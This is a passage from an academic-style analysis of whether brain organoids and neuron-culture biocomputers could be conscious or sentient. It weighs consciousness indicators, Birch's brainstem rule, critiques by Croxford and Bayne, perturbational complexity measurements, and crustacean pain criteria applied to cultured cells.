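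A defender of the free energy principle could reply that the good arrangement is itself an implicit model of the game. That may be a legitimate way to describe the culture, but it would apply equally to anything that settles into a stable relation with its surroundings. PP-1 would then no longer be useful as an indicator, since it is meant to distinguish systems that process input in a particular way.

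There is still reason to score PP-1 "unknown" rather than "absent". *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* mentions research on how a culture's spontaneous activity reorganises into predictive patterns without supervision. This is closer to what PP-1 requires than a higher score at Pong, because it concerns what the network does with its inputs. The reservoir's result on the chaotic series isn't evidence for PP-1, because the trained readout made those predictions.

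The most direct test would measure the network's response to surprise without using a game. An experimenter could deliver regular pulses at site A, occasionally replace one with a pulse at site B, and measure the response to B. A large response might mean that the network had predicted A, or that repeated pulses had fatigued the synapses near A but not those near B. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a second sequence in which B is just as rare but the other pulses are spread over many sites in random order, so there is nothing to predict. The synapses near B would be about equally fatigued in both sequences, so if B caused a larger response in the regular one, prediction would be a better explanation than fatigue.

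Researchers could also leave out a pulse. Activity at the time the pulse was due can't be a response to it, but could come from a rhythm left over from earlier pulses. Varying the interval and adding a cue that announces the omission would help to distinguish a prediction error from a leftover rhythm. To score the indicator as "present", researchers would also have to show that the error signal changed the network's later predictions. The same tests would work on all three systems.

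### Agency: learning and competing goals

AE-1 first requires learning from feedback. Of the two closed-loop systems, the evidence for this is stronger for the pole organoid, because the navigation study had no control with unrelated feedback. But Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule fixed during each trial, so any learning took place in the cells. The reservoir organoid received no feedback, so it scores "absent".

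Adaptation by itself would be too low a bar. In their paper on agency, Kagan and colleagues describe three classes of system. A "Class I" system reacts directly to its input. A "Class II" system has an internal state but transforms its input by a fixed rule. In a "Class III" system, the rule itself changes with the system's own output:

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

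$I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response, $T_t$ the current rule, $G$ the way the rule changes, and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. Neuron cultures belong to Class III. So does one of the paper's simulated examples, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past input) with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. Kagan and colleagues regard Class III processing as necessary but not sufficient for agency. An assessor who credited a culture with AE-1 because its responses changed would have to credit the memristor too.

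The second half of AE-1 is about goals. In the navigation task, the goal of reaching food exists in the simulation's scoring rule, and the scrambling rule from the Pong example could improve the cells' play without anything in the network representing food. The pole organoid's improvement doesn't require anything in the tissue to represent a balanced pole either. This kind of learning might produce a habit, which is a fixed response to a signal that doesn't adjust when the value of its result changes.

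Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed action in rats by changing the value of a reward. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, then eats its fill of that food elsewhere. When it returns to the lever, the experimenter checks whether it presses less often before it receives any more food there. A rat that presses less must be using what it knows about the result of pressing.

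A culture could face a similar test:

1. Train it in a world with two targets, each followed by its own orderly pattern of pulses.
2. Outside the game, follow one of those patterns with random pulses many times.
3. Return to the game with all feedback switched off, and record which target the agent approaches first.
4. Repeat with the other pattern in other cultures, to rule out a general effect of the extra stimulation.

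If the culture avoided the target whose pattern now led to noise, that would show that its choices depend on the expected result. The experimenter could then make the targets compete, for instance by making one closer and the other more valuable, and check whether the culture's preference changed with the distance. Success would move AE-1 to "present". Failure would be harder to interpret, since the cells might not have connected the patterns with the noise.

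It is debatable whether AE-1 should require flexible goals. The word "especially" in its definition implies that they strengthen the case but aren't necessary, so a more generous assessor could score the pole organoid "present" for learning alone. "Partial" seems better because the organoid's gains were short-lived and relied on software.

### Embodiment: modelling the effects of one's own actions

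AE-2 requires a model of how the system's outputs change its inputs, but the system doesn't need arms or legs. Animals use such a model to tell their own movements from movements in the world. For example, when you turn your head, the image on your retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to spin.

Both closed-loop systems have outputs that affect their inputs, so they have something to model, but neither needs a model to do well. In the navigation task, three fixed responses are enough: turn left if the smell is to the left, go forward if it is ahead, and turn right otherwise. These work even when the food is directly behind the agent, where the signal is ambiguous. The agent turns right, which puts the food on its right. The signal stays the same, so the agent turns right again and faces the food. It never has to anticipate how a turn will change the smell.

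A simple rule can also keep a pole up for a while, by pushing the cart the way the pole is leaning. Higher scores at either task are therefore weak evidence about AE-2, and even perfect navigation would not show whether a system meets it.

Evidence that a culture models its own actions has to come from what it predicts will follow them. If the smell is to the left and the agent turns left, the next signal should usually be "ahead". An experimenter could let the culture play normally but occasionally send "left" again after such a turn. A culture that models its actions should react differently to this "left" than to one that normally follows a move.

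Ordinary sequence learning could cause the same reaction, because "ahead" often follows "left" in the game. To control for this, the experimenter could record a session and later replay all its pulses, including the false ones, to the same culture with its spikes disconnected from the game. The culture would then receive the same sequence of signals, but its actions would no longer produce them. If the extra reaction appeared only in live play, and depended on which move the culture had just made, it would be evidence that the culture models how its outputs affect its inputs. To show that the culture uses this model, the experimenter could briefly withhold the smell signal after a turn. A culture with a working model should still tend to choose the right next move, even without a signal to react to. The experimenter could run the same test on the pole organoid using false angles.

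The reservoir organoid scores "absent" because of how the system is designed. Its spikes go to the readout and never affect the next input, so there is no relation between its spikes and later input for it to learn.

### Two earlier assessments

Few researchers have assessed this kind of tissue against the theories of consciousness one at a time. Montoya and Montoya did so for DishBrain and reached a conclusion about each theory. Owen and colleagues set out what three theories would require of organoids in general, but deliberately did not judge whether any organoid is conscious.

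| Theory | Montoya and Montoya on DishBrain | Owen and colleagues on organoids |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Does not fit, because recurrence is very limited | Not assessed separately |
| Global workspace | Does not fit, because most of the required systems are missing | Would need a workspace, specialised systems and connections between them |
| Higher-order | Does not fit, because there is no self-awareness | Not assessed |
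| Temporal circuit hypothesis | Not assessed | Would need a balance between attention to the self and attention to the environment |
| Integrated information | Fits | Would need a maximum of integrated information, Φ |

Montoya and Montoya's results for the workspace and higher-order theories are close to the scores given here. They are stricter on recurrence because they argue from DishBrain's lack of cortical layers and complex areas. RPT-1 is deliberately defined without such anatomical details, so a flat culture can still score "partial".

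Their positive conclusion comes from IIT, and it is the weakest part of the paper. They infer that Φ is plainly above zero from the cells' firing rates and from how firing changed with the input. Firing rates can't show this, because a thousand unconnected neurons, each on its own electrode, would also fire in response to pulses. Their Φ as a whole would be zero, since dividing them into groups would lose nothing. DishBrain's neurons were connected, and its Φ may well be above zero, but the evidence for that would have to come from the cells' effects on one another.

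The paper also describes the culture's recurrence as "very limited" when discussing Lamme's theory, which is hard to reconcile with its description, under IIT, of dense connections that integrate a large amount of information in the same culture. High Φ depends on signals travelling in both directions, so a culture with hardly any recurrence would be a poor candidate for it.

The published referee reports on *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* help explain its emphasis on IIT. One referee suggested using the established theories as the standard and comparing DishBrain with each. Montoya and Montoya replied that they wanted to know which theory had predicted that such a culture might be conscious, and that the article had been requested for a special issue on IIT. A theory that attributes some consciousness to very many systems will easily attribute it to this one, so its prediction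 gives little reason to believe that the culture is conscious. The idea has spread anyway. Talavera and Ulmann write in their overview that organoids are at least somewhat conscious under IIT.

Owen and colleagues are more careful about what IIT requires. The theory attributes consciousness only to the set of elements where Φ reaches a maximum, and excludes other sets that overlap with it, so it isn't enough for Φ to be above zero somewhere in the tissue. A culture might therefore contain several small, separate maxima and no single subject. They also point out that a kidney organoid would be conscious on this theory if it had such a maximum, which few people would accept.

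Their other addition is the temporal circuit hypothesis, which none of the fourteen indicators is based on. It holds that consciousness depends on a continual shift between a brain network directed at the self and another directed at the environment, and that a region called the anterior insula regulates this shift. Both networks become active less often in people under anaesthesia. A CL1 culture also alternates, between spontaneous activity and responses to pulses, but its spontaneous firing does not represent a self, and the software sets the timing of the pulses. The culture might still pass if the indicator were loosely worded.

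## Weighing anatomy and brain signals

The functional indicators deliberately leave out anatomy, but anatomy is relevant evidence when the system being assessed is living tissue. Neurologists know a good deal about which parts of the brain people can lose without losing consciousness, and they can measure electrical responses that differ between conscious and unconscious patients. Nearly all of this evidence comes from whole brains, so an assessor has to decide how much of it applies to cells on a chip.

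### Five positions on which structures matter

In his paper on organoids, Birch sets out five positions on which brain structures sentience requires. Researchers disagree about which is correct, but he thinks they should all accept that each one is realistic. He calls this agreement about the range of reasonable options a "meta-consensus". The last column of the table, which is not from Birch, applies each position to a chip of cortical neurons.

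| Position | What sentience requires | What a chip of cortical neurons has |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primates, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex | No prefrontal cortex |
| R2 | Mechanisms special to the neocortex of mammals | Similar neurons, without the cortex's architecture |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or structures that do a similar job in other animals, such as the pallium in birds | Similar neurons, with little sign that they do the job |
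| R4 | Structures below the cortex, especially the midbrain, and only in vertebrates | None of these structures |
| R5 | The same structures, or others that do a similar job, such as the central complex in insects | None of these structures, and no known equivalent |

The midbrain is the top of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have defended theories that the midbrain can support a minimal form of sentience without any cortex. These theories fit R4 or R5, while global workspace theory, perceptual reality monitoring and recurrent processing theory fit R3 best. Most of the fourteen functional indicators are therefore poor guides to R4 and R5.

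Birch excludes views outside this range. He considers a theory too inclusive if it allows that the spinal cord could be sentient by itself, and too restrictive if it requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also considers the full version of IIT too speculative to guide practical decisions.

Researchers who emphasise the midbrain's role in sentience tend to take animal sentience most seriously, because so many animals have a midbrain or something like it. But they have little reason to worry about a chip of cortical cells, which has no midbrain. Researchers who emphasise the cortex are often more sceptical about sentience in fish and insects, but they have more reason to worry about the chip.

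### Why neuron counts mislead

Birch does not think organoids are too small to be sentient, because he takes seriously the possibility that bees, with around a million neurons, are sentient. DishBrain had about as many cells as a bee has neurons, but that is no reason to think it had a bee's mental life.

The number of neurons in a brain region reveals little about its role in consciousness. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet there is strong evidence that the cerebellum is not the seat of consciousness. People born without one have problems with movement, but their thinking can develop normally.

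The cerebellum also complicates two of the functional indicators, AE-2 and PP-1. It seems to model the expected sensory results of a person's actions and register prediction errors, which is close to what those indicators describe. If billions of neurons can do this without generating experience, passing the tests for those two indicators alone would be only modest evidence that a culture is conscious.

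### The brainstem rule

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions. The evidence must also be detailed enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions.

His brainstem rule describes one way for an organoid of any size to qualify as a sentience candidate. The organoid has to develop a functioning brainstem, or grow nerve fibres into one, and the brainstem has to regulate arousal and lead to sleep-wake cycles.

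The rule builds on a rare agreement among all five positions that a person whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not sentient. This is why doctors may remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. According to the midbrain theories, the top of the brainstem contains the mechanism that produces sentience. According to the cortical theories, the brainstem enables sentience but doesn't produce it, much as a power cable enables a computer to run a program.

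Nothing suggests that any of the biocomputers described so far meets the rule. The CL1 culture that looked for food contained cells from the cortex and hippocampus, and the pole-balancing organoids were cortical. Researchers often want to isolate cortical circuits from the signals of deeper structures. *Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids* presents this isolation as an advantage for studying those circuits.

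Future machines could be different. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, review models of the midbrain and hindbrain, as well as assembloids that join midbrain tissue to the striatum, a deep structure involved in movement. They list immature neurons, a limited blood supply and a lack of extensive connections as major problems. Midbrain cells would satisfy the rule only if they worked as a brainstem.

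Connecting organoids to animal tissue might be a quicker route to a sentience candidate. Birch describes a 2019 experiment in which organoids grew connections into a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. He imagines a version with a whole living mouse brainstem, and argues that, to be consistent, we should treat such a system as a sentience candidate.

A system that fails the rule could still qualify in other ways, because Birch presents the rule as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The comparison with brain death is also imperfect, because a person who loses the brainstem can't maintain coordinated activity across the cortex, whereas neuron cultures produce synchronised activity without ever having had a brainstem.

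### Arousal supplied by electronics

Birch's rule covers a functional equivalent of a brainstem, "even if artificial", a provision he keeps in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). It would therefore include a machine that used pulses or drugs to keep cortical tissue in an alert state, which a rule about biological brainstems would miss. His example is a future patient who recovers from a brain injury with an artificial brainstem and would clearly be a sentience candidate. He thinks small devices that could regulate an organoid in the same way may arrive much sooner, and he urges caution about attempts to build them.

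It is hard to know what should count as equivalent. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) grew rat cortical neurons on electrode arrays, where the cells fired in synchronised bursts that resembled the slow waves of deep sleep. When the team added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousal signals, the bursts broke up and the slow waves weakened. A pump that added the drug every morning and washed it out every evening might therefore produce something like a sleep-wake cycle. If that were enough, almost any culture could be made into a sentience candidate by giving it the drug on a schedule.

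A stricter reading would require the device to do more of what a brainstem does. It would have to respond to the tissue's own activity and change the state of the whole network, so that the network processes the same input differently in each state. The CL1's task pulses don't meet this standard because they aren't meant to switch the culture between sleep-like and wake-like states.

The rule could still miss a machine that kept its tissue permanently in a wake-like state. The tissue would have no sleep-wake cycles, but a person who stays awake is still sentient. Assessors should treat the cycles as evidence that something regulates arousal, but shouldn't dismiss a system just because it lacks them.

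Such a device also doesn't fit Birch's reasons for the rule. He relies on the midbrain theories, which hold that the brainstem itself brings together the information that matters. A device that merely kept cortical cells active would not do that. It would meet the cortical theories' requirement that something keep the cortex active, but those theories also require the cortex to do the right things. The functional scores would then matter more, and today's cultures score low on them.

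### The case against disembodied organoids

In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) go further than Birch, arguing that organoids with no sensory input or motor output are not plausible candidates for consciousness, even if the tissue improves. Because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, they look for constraints that should hold under a wide range of theories rather than relying on any single one.

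The first is embodiment. Some philosophers think perceptual experience is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings, so a brain without a body couldn't have it. Croxford and Bayne consider this view too controversial, and it fits dreams and mental imagery poorly. They propose a weaker constraint, that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has had a body and interacted with the world.

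This is meant to hold even if consciousness depends only on what happens inside the head. Many brain states, such as those in seizures and dreamless sleep, don't seem to support consciousness, so a brain needs the right kind of internal organisation. All the brains known to have this organisation developed in bodies, where input from the senses and organs strengthened some connections and removed others. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes have permanent problems seeing shapes if the cataracts are removed after the age of 10, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults see normally again after surgery, even if they have it decades later.

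Dreams are an obvious objection, since a dreaming brain is largely cut off from the world. Croxford and Bayne reply that the dreamer's brain has already had years of experience. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered text might conceivably be able to read, but in practice nobody learns to read that way.

Their second constraint is representation. Most theories treat experiences as representations of something, and Croxford and Bayne argue that a physical pattern represents something only if a system can use it that way. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the letters "dragon", but the pattern isn't a word unless something treats it as one. They think current organoids are very unlikely to contain anything that uses neural activity as a representation.

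One could reply that an organoid might inherit representations from the brain it resembles, since it could grow something similar to the human cortex's maps of the body. Croxford and Bayne answer that these maps need signals from a body to mature. The right structure is also not enough, because a 3D-printed model of such a map would have it without representing anything.

Croxford and Bayne also disagree with Birch about isolated midbrains. On their reading of Merker, the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings, and a midbrain in a dish would have neither. Birch argues that an organoid with a working brainstem would resemble a brain that had lost its body, and that we couldn't be confident that the loss had ended such a brain's sentience. Croxford and Bayne can accept this claim about brains that have lost their bodies, because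 they allow that such a brain might stay conscious for a while.

The argument depends on whether history matters in itself or only because of the wiring it produces. If only the wiring matters, tissue that reached the same organisation by another route should count too. Croxford and Bayne consider such a route extremely unlikely but not impossible, so their argument supports a low credence in consciousness without ruling it out.

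### What a closed loop changes

Croxford and Bayne explicitly exempt organoids connected to robots or computers, which need not violate either constraint. Kosik (2024), another sceptic, writes in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* that the lack of a body is a "fatal flaw" in the view of people who think cognition depends on one, but expects the possibility of consciousness to look more serious once closed loops and robotic attachments are combined with more brain-like circuits. A biocomputer company therefore can't assume that the case against consciousness in disembodied organoids applies directly to its product.

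Many of the reasons behind the case still apply, though. The embodiment argument is about development, and the CL1 culture had matured on the chip for about two months before it began to look for food. A run of 150 steps lasted 15 to 30 minutes, which is very little experience compared with what shapes an infant's brain. In the pole task, the organoid received the angle of a pole, while an infant learning to balance uses muscles and senses that have been developing with the brain since before birth. This limits UC Santa Cruz's comparison of the task to the balancing problem that every infant must solve to become a toddler.

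Open-loop machines, such as the Braille reader, fall even further short of what the argument requires, because their tissue does not act on the world at all.

The representation argument depends on whether the assessor judges the whole machine or only the tissue. In a closed loop, the decoder uses the cells' spikes to choose a move, so the whole machine easily counts as a system that uses representations. But Croxford and Bayne also consider laptops and self-driving cars clearly representational. If the assessor judges the tissue alone, something in the tissue must use the representations. The cells that drive the cart in the pole task do respond to activity elsewhere in the organoid, but they may only be relaying it. Kosik makes the same point about neurons trained to mirror their input, and compares crediting them with representation to crediting a camera with vision.

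Kosik discusses paralysed patients who move a robotic arm by thought. Electrodes record from a small set of neurons, and software turns their activity into movement, much as in a biocomputer. But the patient has a whole brain that forms the intention and learns to activate those neurons, which the loop of neurons, electrodes and software does not provide by itself.

The embodiment argument would weaken much more if a company grew cells inside a closed loop from an early stage, with rich input and some control over their own nutrient supply. Interaction would then have shaped the tissue's connections, and the machine would need a new assessment even if it were no better at finding food.

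### The perturbational complexity index

Since tissue in a dish can't report an experience, some researchers hope to measure consciousness from its electrical activity. The leading proposal uses the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how complex the brain's response is to a brief disturbance. In a patient, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex through the skull, and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes a version with 62 channels that covers the 300 milliseconds after the pulse.
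2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals.
3. Make a grid of places and times. Enter 1 wherever the pulse caused a statistically significant response and 0 everywhere else.
4. Compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. The more varied the grid, the less it compresses.
5. Adjust the result for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

If $C$ is the Lempel-Ziv complexity, $L$ the number of entries in the grid and $H$ the grid's entropy (calculated from the proportion of 1s, in the same way as the entropy of DishBrain's firing), then

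$$\mathrm{PCI} = \frac{C \log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

The index is low if the response stays near the site of the pulse, because most of the grid is empty. It is also low if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because the grid is repetitive. *'Consciousnessoids'* explains that a high value requires the disturbance to reach many parts of the network and those parts to respond differently. This combination of integration and variety is also central to IIT, which inspired the index.

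In patients, the index agrees fairly well with other evidence of consciousness. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives a range of 0.19 to 0.31 for people in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 for people in a minimally conscious state, who show limited signs of awareness. In rats, *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* found that the index falls sharply under anaesthesia.

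The index does not measure how vivid or unusual an experience is. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* found no significant change in it after people took psilocybin, a psychedelic drug.

*Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* describes a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini to use this approach on organoids. The approach is attractive because it requires neither behaviour nor an understanding of instructions. Electrode arrays can also replace both the magnetic pulse and the scalp recording.

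Colombi and colleagues, who include Massimini, tried this with their rat cultures. They sent a pulse every five seconds, 120 times at each of two sites, and sorted the spikes from 60 channels into 100 time bins, giving a grid of 6,000 entries. They then repeated the procedure with carbachol to see whether the index would rise as it does when a brain wakes up.

The index rose by 22% on average, compared with about 80% in brain slices and 100% in people who wake from deep sleep. The 22% may be too high. In one of the nine experiments, far fewer entries in the grid were 1s after the drug, which lowered $H$ and so raised the index, although the response didn't look any more complex. Without that experiment, the rise was 11% and no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.067$).

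Carbachol, an arousing drug, removed much of the culture's sleep-like rhythm but did not produce the complex response of an awake brain. Colombi and colleagues suggest that such a drug isn't enough if a network lacks the right architecture. A change of rhythm is therefore weak evidence that an artificial brainstem has done a real brainstem's job.

The numbers also show why the clinical ranges should not be applied to neurons in a dish. In another of the experiments, the index rose from 0.22 to 0.35 in a flat layer of rat neurons with no particular anatomy. In a patient, that rise would be a move from the vegetative range into the minimally conscious one. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing such values with human ones, partly because the techniques and scales differ. Their electrodes were a fifth of a millimetre apart, while a scalp recording covers the whole cortex.

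Researchers calibrated PCI on people whose consciousness they could check in other ways, such as by asking them. This is the main problem with using it on organoids, and better equipment would not solve it. Croxford and Bayne point out that nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid, or whether the human results apply at all. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* raises the same difficulty for theories of consciousness, nearly all of which rest on data from adults who can report their experiences. Kosik noted in 2024 that no PCI data were available for organoids. A three-dimensional culture may well score higher than a flat one, but without a calibrated threshold, researchers couldn't conclude from the score that it was conscious.

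For now, the index is more useful for comparing versions of the same tissue. If a new growth method doubled the index, the assessor would know that signals were traveling and interacting in richer ways, and could look more closely at recurrence and integration.

### Oscillations like those of preterm infants

The most widely discussed signal from organoids is a pattern of brain waves. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues reported weekly recordings from cortical organoids kept alive for ten months. The organoids alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts of synchronised firing. Over time the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular. Brain activity in preterm infants develops in a broadly similar way.

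The team then trained a statistical model only on preterm infants' brain recordings to estimate developmental age. When they applied it to organoids more than 25 weeks old, its age estimates were better than chance and moderately correlated with the organoids' actual ages.

The resemblance between organoid and fetal brain activity is easy to overstate. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* says that six-month-old organoids had activity "resembling mid-to-late-stage fetuses". But the model relied on features that change with age in both groups, and did not measure how similar the groups were overall. A model trained to estimate children's ages from their heights would also do better than chance at ranking saplings by age, because both grow taller. The organoid model used several features of the recordings, so the resemblance is closer than that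 between children and saplings, but the model could have succeeded even if the two groups' activity differed greatly.

Even a perfect match would leave the question of consciousness open. Croxford and Bayne argue that the infants' intermittent bursts may be part of the groundwork for later cognition and have no direct connection with experience. Colombi and colleagues' flat rat cultures also produced synchronised bursts, so these are not unique to organoids.

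More complex spontaneous activity wouldn't be conclusive. In the same rat cultures, carbachol raised a measure of spontaneous complexity by about 130%, far more than it raised the PCI. This is probably because the neurons fired more independently, which makes activity look varied without making the network more integrated.

The result does show that cortical tissue can follow part of its normal timetable outside a body. Birch called it a wake-up call for that reason, but stressed that the organoids were not equivalent to infants' brains. Anyone who keeps tissue alive for many months should therefore expect it to change, and not assume that an assessment at two months still holds at ten.

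### Is it too early to dismiss the possibility?

Some researchers think the sceptics have become too confident. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (*Patterns*) that the usual objections describe temporary limits. Laboratories are already adding blood vessels and microglia (the brain's immune cells) to organoids. Some organoids have patterns of gene activity that resemble those of a fetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception, just before the thalamus and cortex connect at 24 to 28 weeks.

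Wood and colleagues argue mainly from natural development. Heart organoids begin to beat on their own once they mature. Brain organoids follow the same genetic program that leads to consciousness in a fetus, so Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness should be the one function that never appears. They put the burden of proof on the sceptics. They also see a tension in praising organoids as faithful models of the brain while denying that organoids could have its most important feature.

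Kosik, one of the sceptics they criticise, had set out his reasons in the same journal a year earlier. Organoids lack the intricate circuits in the upper layers of the human cortex, and often have no cells at their centre. He also objects to matching organoids with weeks of fetal development, because the genes that control timing can leave some aspects of development ahead of others. An organoid may therefore match a 20-week fetus in one respect but not in another.

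The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Kosik accepts that organoid research may eventually create consciousness, and denies only that current or near-future technology will. Wood and colleagues accept that a mature network could turn out to be an "empty house", with the right structure but no experience. They disagree mostly about how soon the limits of current organoids will be overcome and who bears the burden of proof.

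The comparison with the heart is the weakest part of Wood and colleagues' case. Heart cells can contract without outside information, so an isolated heart organoid can beat. Consciousness may be more like the ability to see shapes, which needs the right input at the right time. The genetic program doesn't show which comparison is better, because in a fetus it always runs inside a body. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help their case much either. Confidently denying consciousness requires an argument, but so does claiming that it is likely, and an assessor can assign it a low credence without proving either side wrong.

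Wood and colleagues also limit their argument to organoids with several brain regions, whether the cells organised themselves freely or a laboratory joined separate regions together. This excludes the pole-balancing organoids, which model a single region, and the CL1 culture, which has cortical and hippocampal neurons but mixes them in a flat layer. If a company switched to multi-region organoids to get better performance, the argument would cover its machines.

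## Testing whether anything could feel good or bad to the cells

Most of the fourteen functional indicators concern perception, attention and control. A culture could meet all of them without being sentient, because any experiences it had might be neutral, like looking at a grey wall. Similarly, patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise a pinprick as painful but aren't bothered by it.

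Calling a training signal a "reward" or a "punishment" also doesn't settle whether it feels good or bad to the cells. Zhou and colleagues call their two kinds of feedback "reinforcing" and "plasticity inducing", and define a favourable outcome as one the designer wants.

### Eight criteria designed for animals

Researchers face a similar problem with animals that can't describe their pain. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) lists eight criteria for assessing pain. Birch co-wrote the paper and led a review that, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), persuaded the UK government to include these animals in its animal sentience bill.

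The criteria are meant to exclude reflexes. When you touch a hot stove, your hand starts to pull back before you feel pain, so withdrawal alone is poor evidence of feeling. The last column of the table applies each criterion to a chip of cortical neurons.

| Criterion | What an animal needs | A chip of cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Has none |
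| Sensory integration | Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Has no such regions, but a closed loop could test whether the cells combine two kinds of input |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Has none |
| Effects of painkillers | Drugs or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm, as they would if they changed pain | Testable, if the effect is specific |
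| Motivational trade-offs | It weighs harm against reward | Testable |
| Flexible self-protection | It guards or tends an injured part in varied ways | Has no body to protect, so a test would need a simulated one |
| Associative learning | It links harm to a neutral signal, or learns a new way to avoid harm | Testable, with a substitute for harm |
| Preference for pain relief | It seeks out a painkiller when injured | Has no painful injury for the drug to relieve |

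The cultures clearly fail the anatomical criteria. Even a whole brain has no nociceptors in its own tissue, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of awake patients. An engineer could build a substitute, such as a sensor that sent a particular pattern of pulses when the culture ran short of oxygen. That signal would track harm to the cells, whereas today's feedback tracks only a game score.

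According to Spichak, researchers already use biocomputers to study how experimental medicines affect learning. Painkillers could be tested on them too, but a drug that quiets all the neurons will weaken every response, including avoidance. A painkiller's effect would count as evidence about pain only if the drug reduced the culture's avoidance of one signal while leaving its responses to neutral signals intact.

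Crump and colleagues consider a preference for pain relief compelling evidence on its own. A similar test on the cells could use a closed loop to release a drug whenever they produced a certain pattern of spikes. But if the pattern became more common, this would show only that the drug reinforced it, since the cells had no pain to relieve.

No culture clearly meets any of the eight criteria, which puts cultures in the lowest of the framework's five grades, "sentience unknown or unlikely". Sentience is unknown if nobody has done the experiments, and unlikely if good experiments show that the criteria are not met. In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, an assessment of octopuses and their relatives, every unmet criterion reflected missing evidence. Cultures are a mixed case, because they definitely lack nociceptors but nobody has tested them for trade-offs. The lack of nociceptors is also weak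 evidence against unpleasant states other than pain, such as distress.

*Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022) compares the complexity of flat cultures to that of Hydrozoa, relatives of jellyfish. Crump and colleagues know of no evidence that jellyfish or sea anemones convincingly meet any of the criteria, so the comparison gives little reason to expect sentience in today's cultures.

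### The signals in use

*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing hardware, considers closed loops with feedback like DishBrain's the most promising way to train living cultures. On the free energy principle, the cells tend to reduce unpredictability, so one could argue that the noise after a mistake feels bad to them. The same argument would attribute unpleasant feelings to a great many other systems, because the principle is meant to apply to self-organising systems in general. People also sometimes enjoy unpredictability, such as a surprising piece of music.

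FinalSpark has tried dopamine instead. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* calls it a "feel-good neurotransmitter". In New Atlas' *Living brain-cell biocomputers are now training on dopamine*, the company's co-founder Fred Jordan talks about using it to "reward" an organoid. Ultraviolet light releases the dopamine from a molecular cage.

*Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment. A program sent the same pulse to each of an organoid's eight electrodes in turn and counted the spikes that followed. When the count rose, the program switched on the light for 0.8 seconds to release dopamine. Over 240 rounds and five hours, the number of spikes generally increased. Jordan and colleagues say a single experiment can't show that the loop caused the increase.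 The light itself might have affected the cells, or dopamine might have made them more excitable regardless of when it arrived. To find out, the team would need to test light without caged dopamine, and dopamine released at times unrelated to the spikes.

Even if dopamine did reinforce the response, that would not show that the organoid enjoyed receiving it. Dopamine's role depends on the circuit it acts on. In crabs, according to Crump and colleagues, it seems to help with learning from unpleasant events, while another chemical, octopamine, helps with learning from attractive ones. In humans, midbrain cells release much of the brain's dopamine, partly according to whether events turn out better than expected. FinalSpark's organoids model the forebrain, and a program controls when they receive dopamine. They express genes typical of the striatum, one of dopamine's main targets, so dopamine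 may well change their connections. Such changes would be enough for reinforcement, but pleasure may require much more of the brain.

### Avoidance without feeling

A culture that reliably avoids a signal may not dislike it. The best reason for doubt comes from rats whose spinal cords researchers had cut, disconnecting the lower part from the brain. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* describes how one group received a shock to a leg muscle whenever the leg was extended. These rats gradually held the leg bent for longer, which reduced the number of shocks. A second group received shocks at the same times as the first, regardless of leg position, and did not learn to do this.

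The isolated spinal cord is presumably not sentient, but it learned from the consequences of a movement. Part of the change was outside the cord. After half an hour of training, the connection between nerve and muscle had strengthened, so the leg stayed bent even after the region of the cord needed for learning was removed.

Neuron cultures can do something similar. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues connected cultures of only 47 to 110 rat neurons to simple tasks in which the right activity stopped the stimulation. The cultures learned to stop it. When they could not learn to control the stimulation, they gradually responded to it less.

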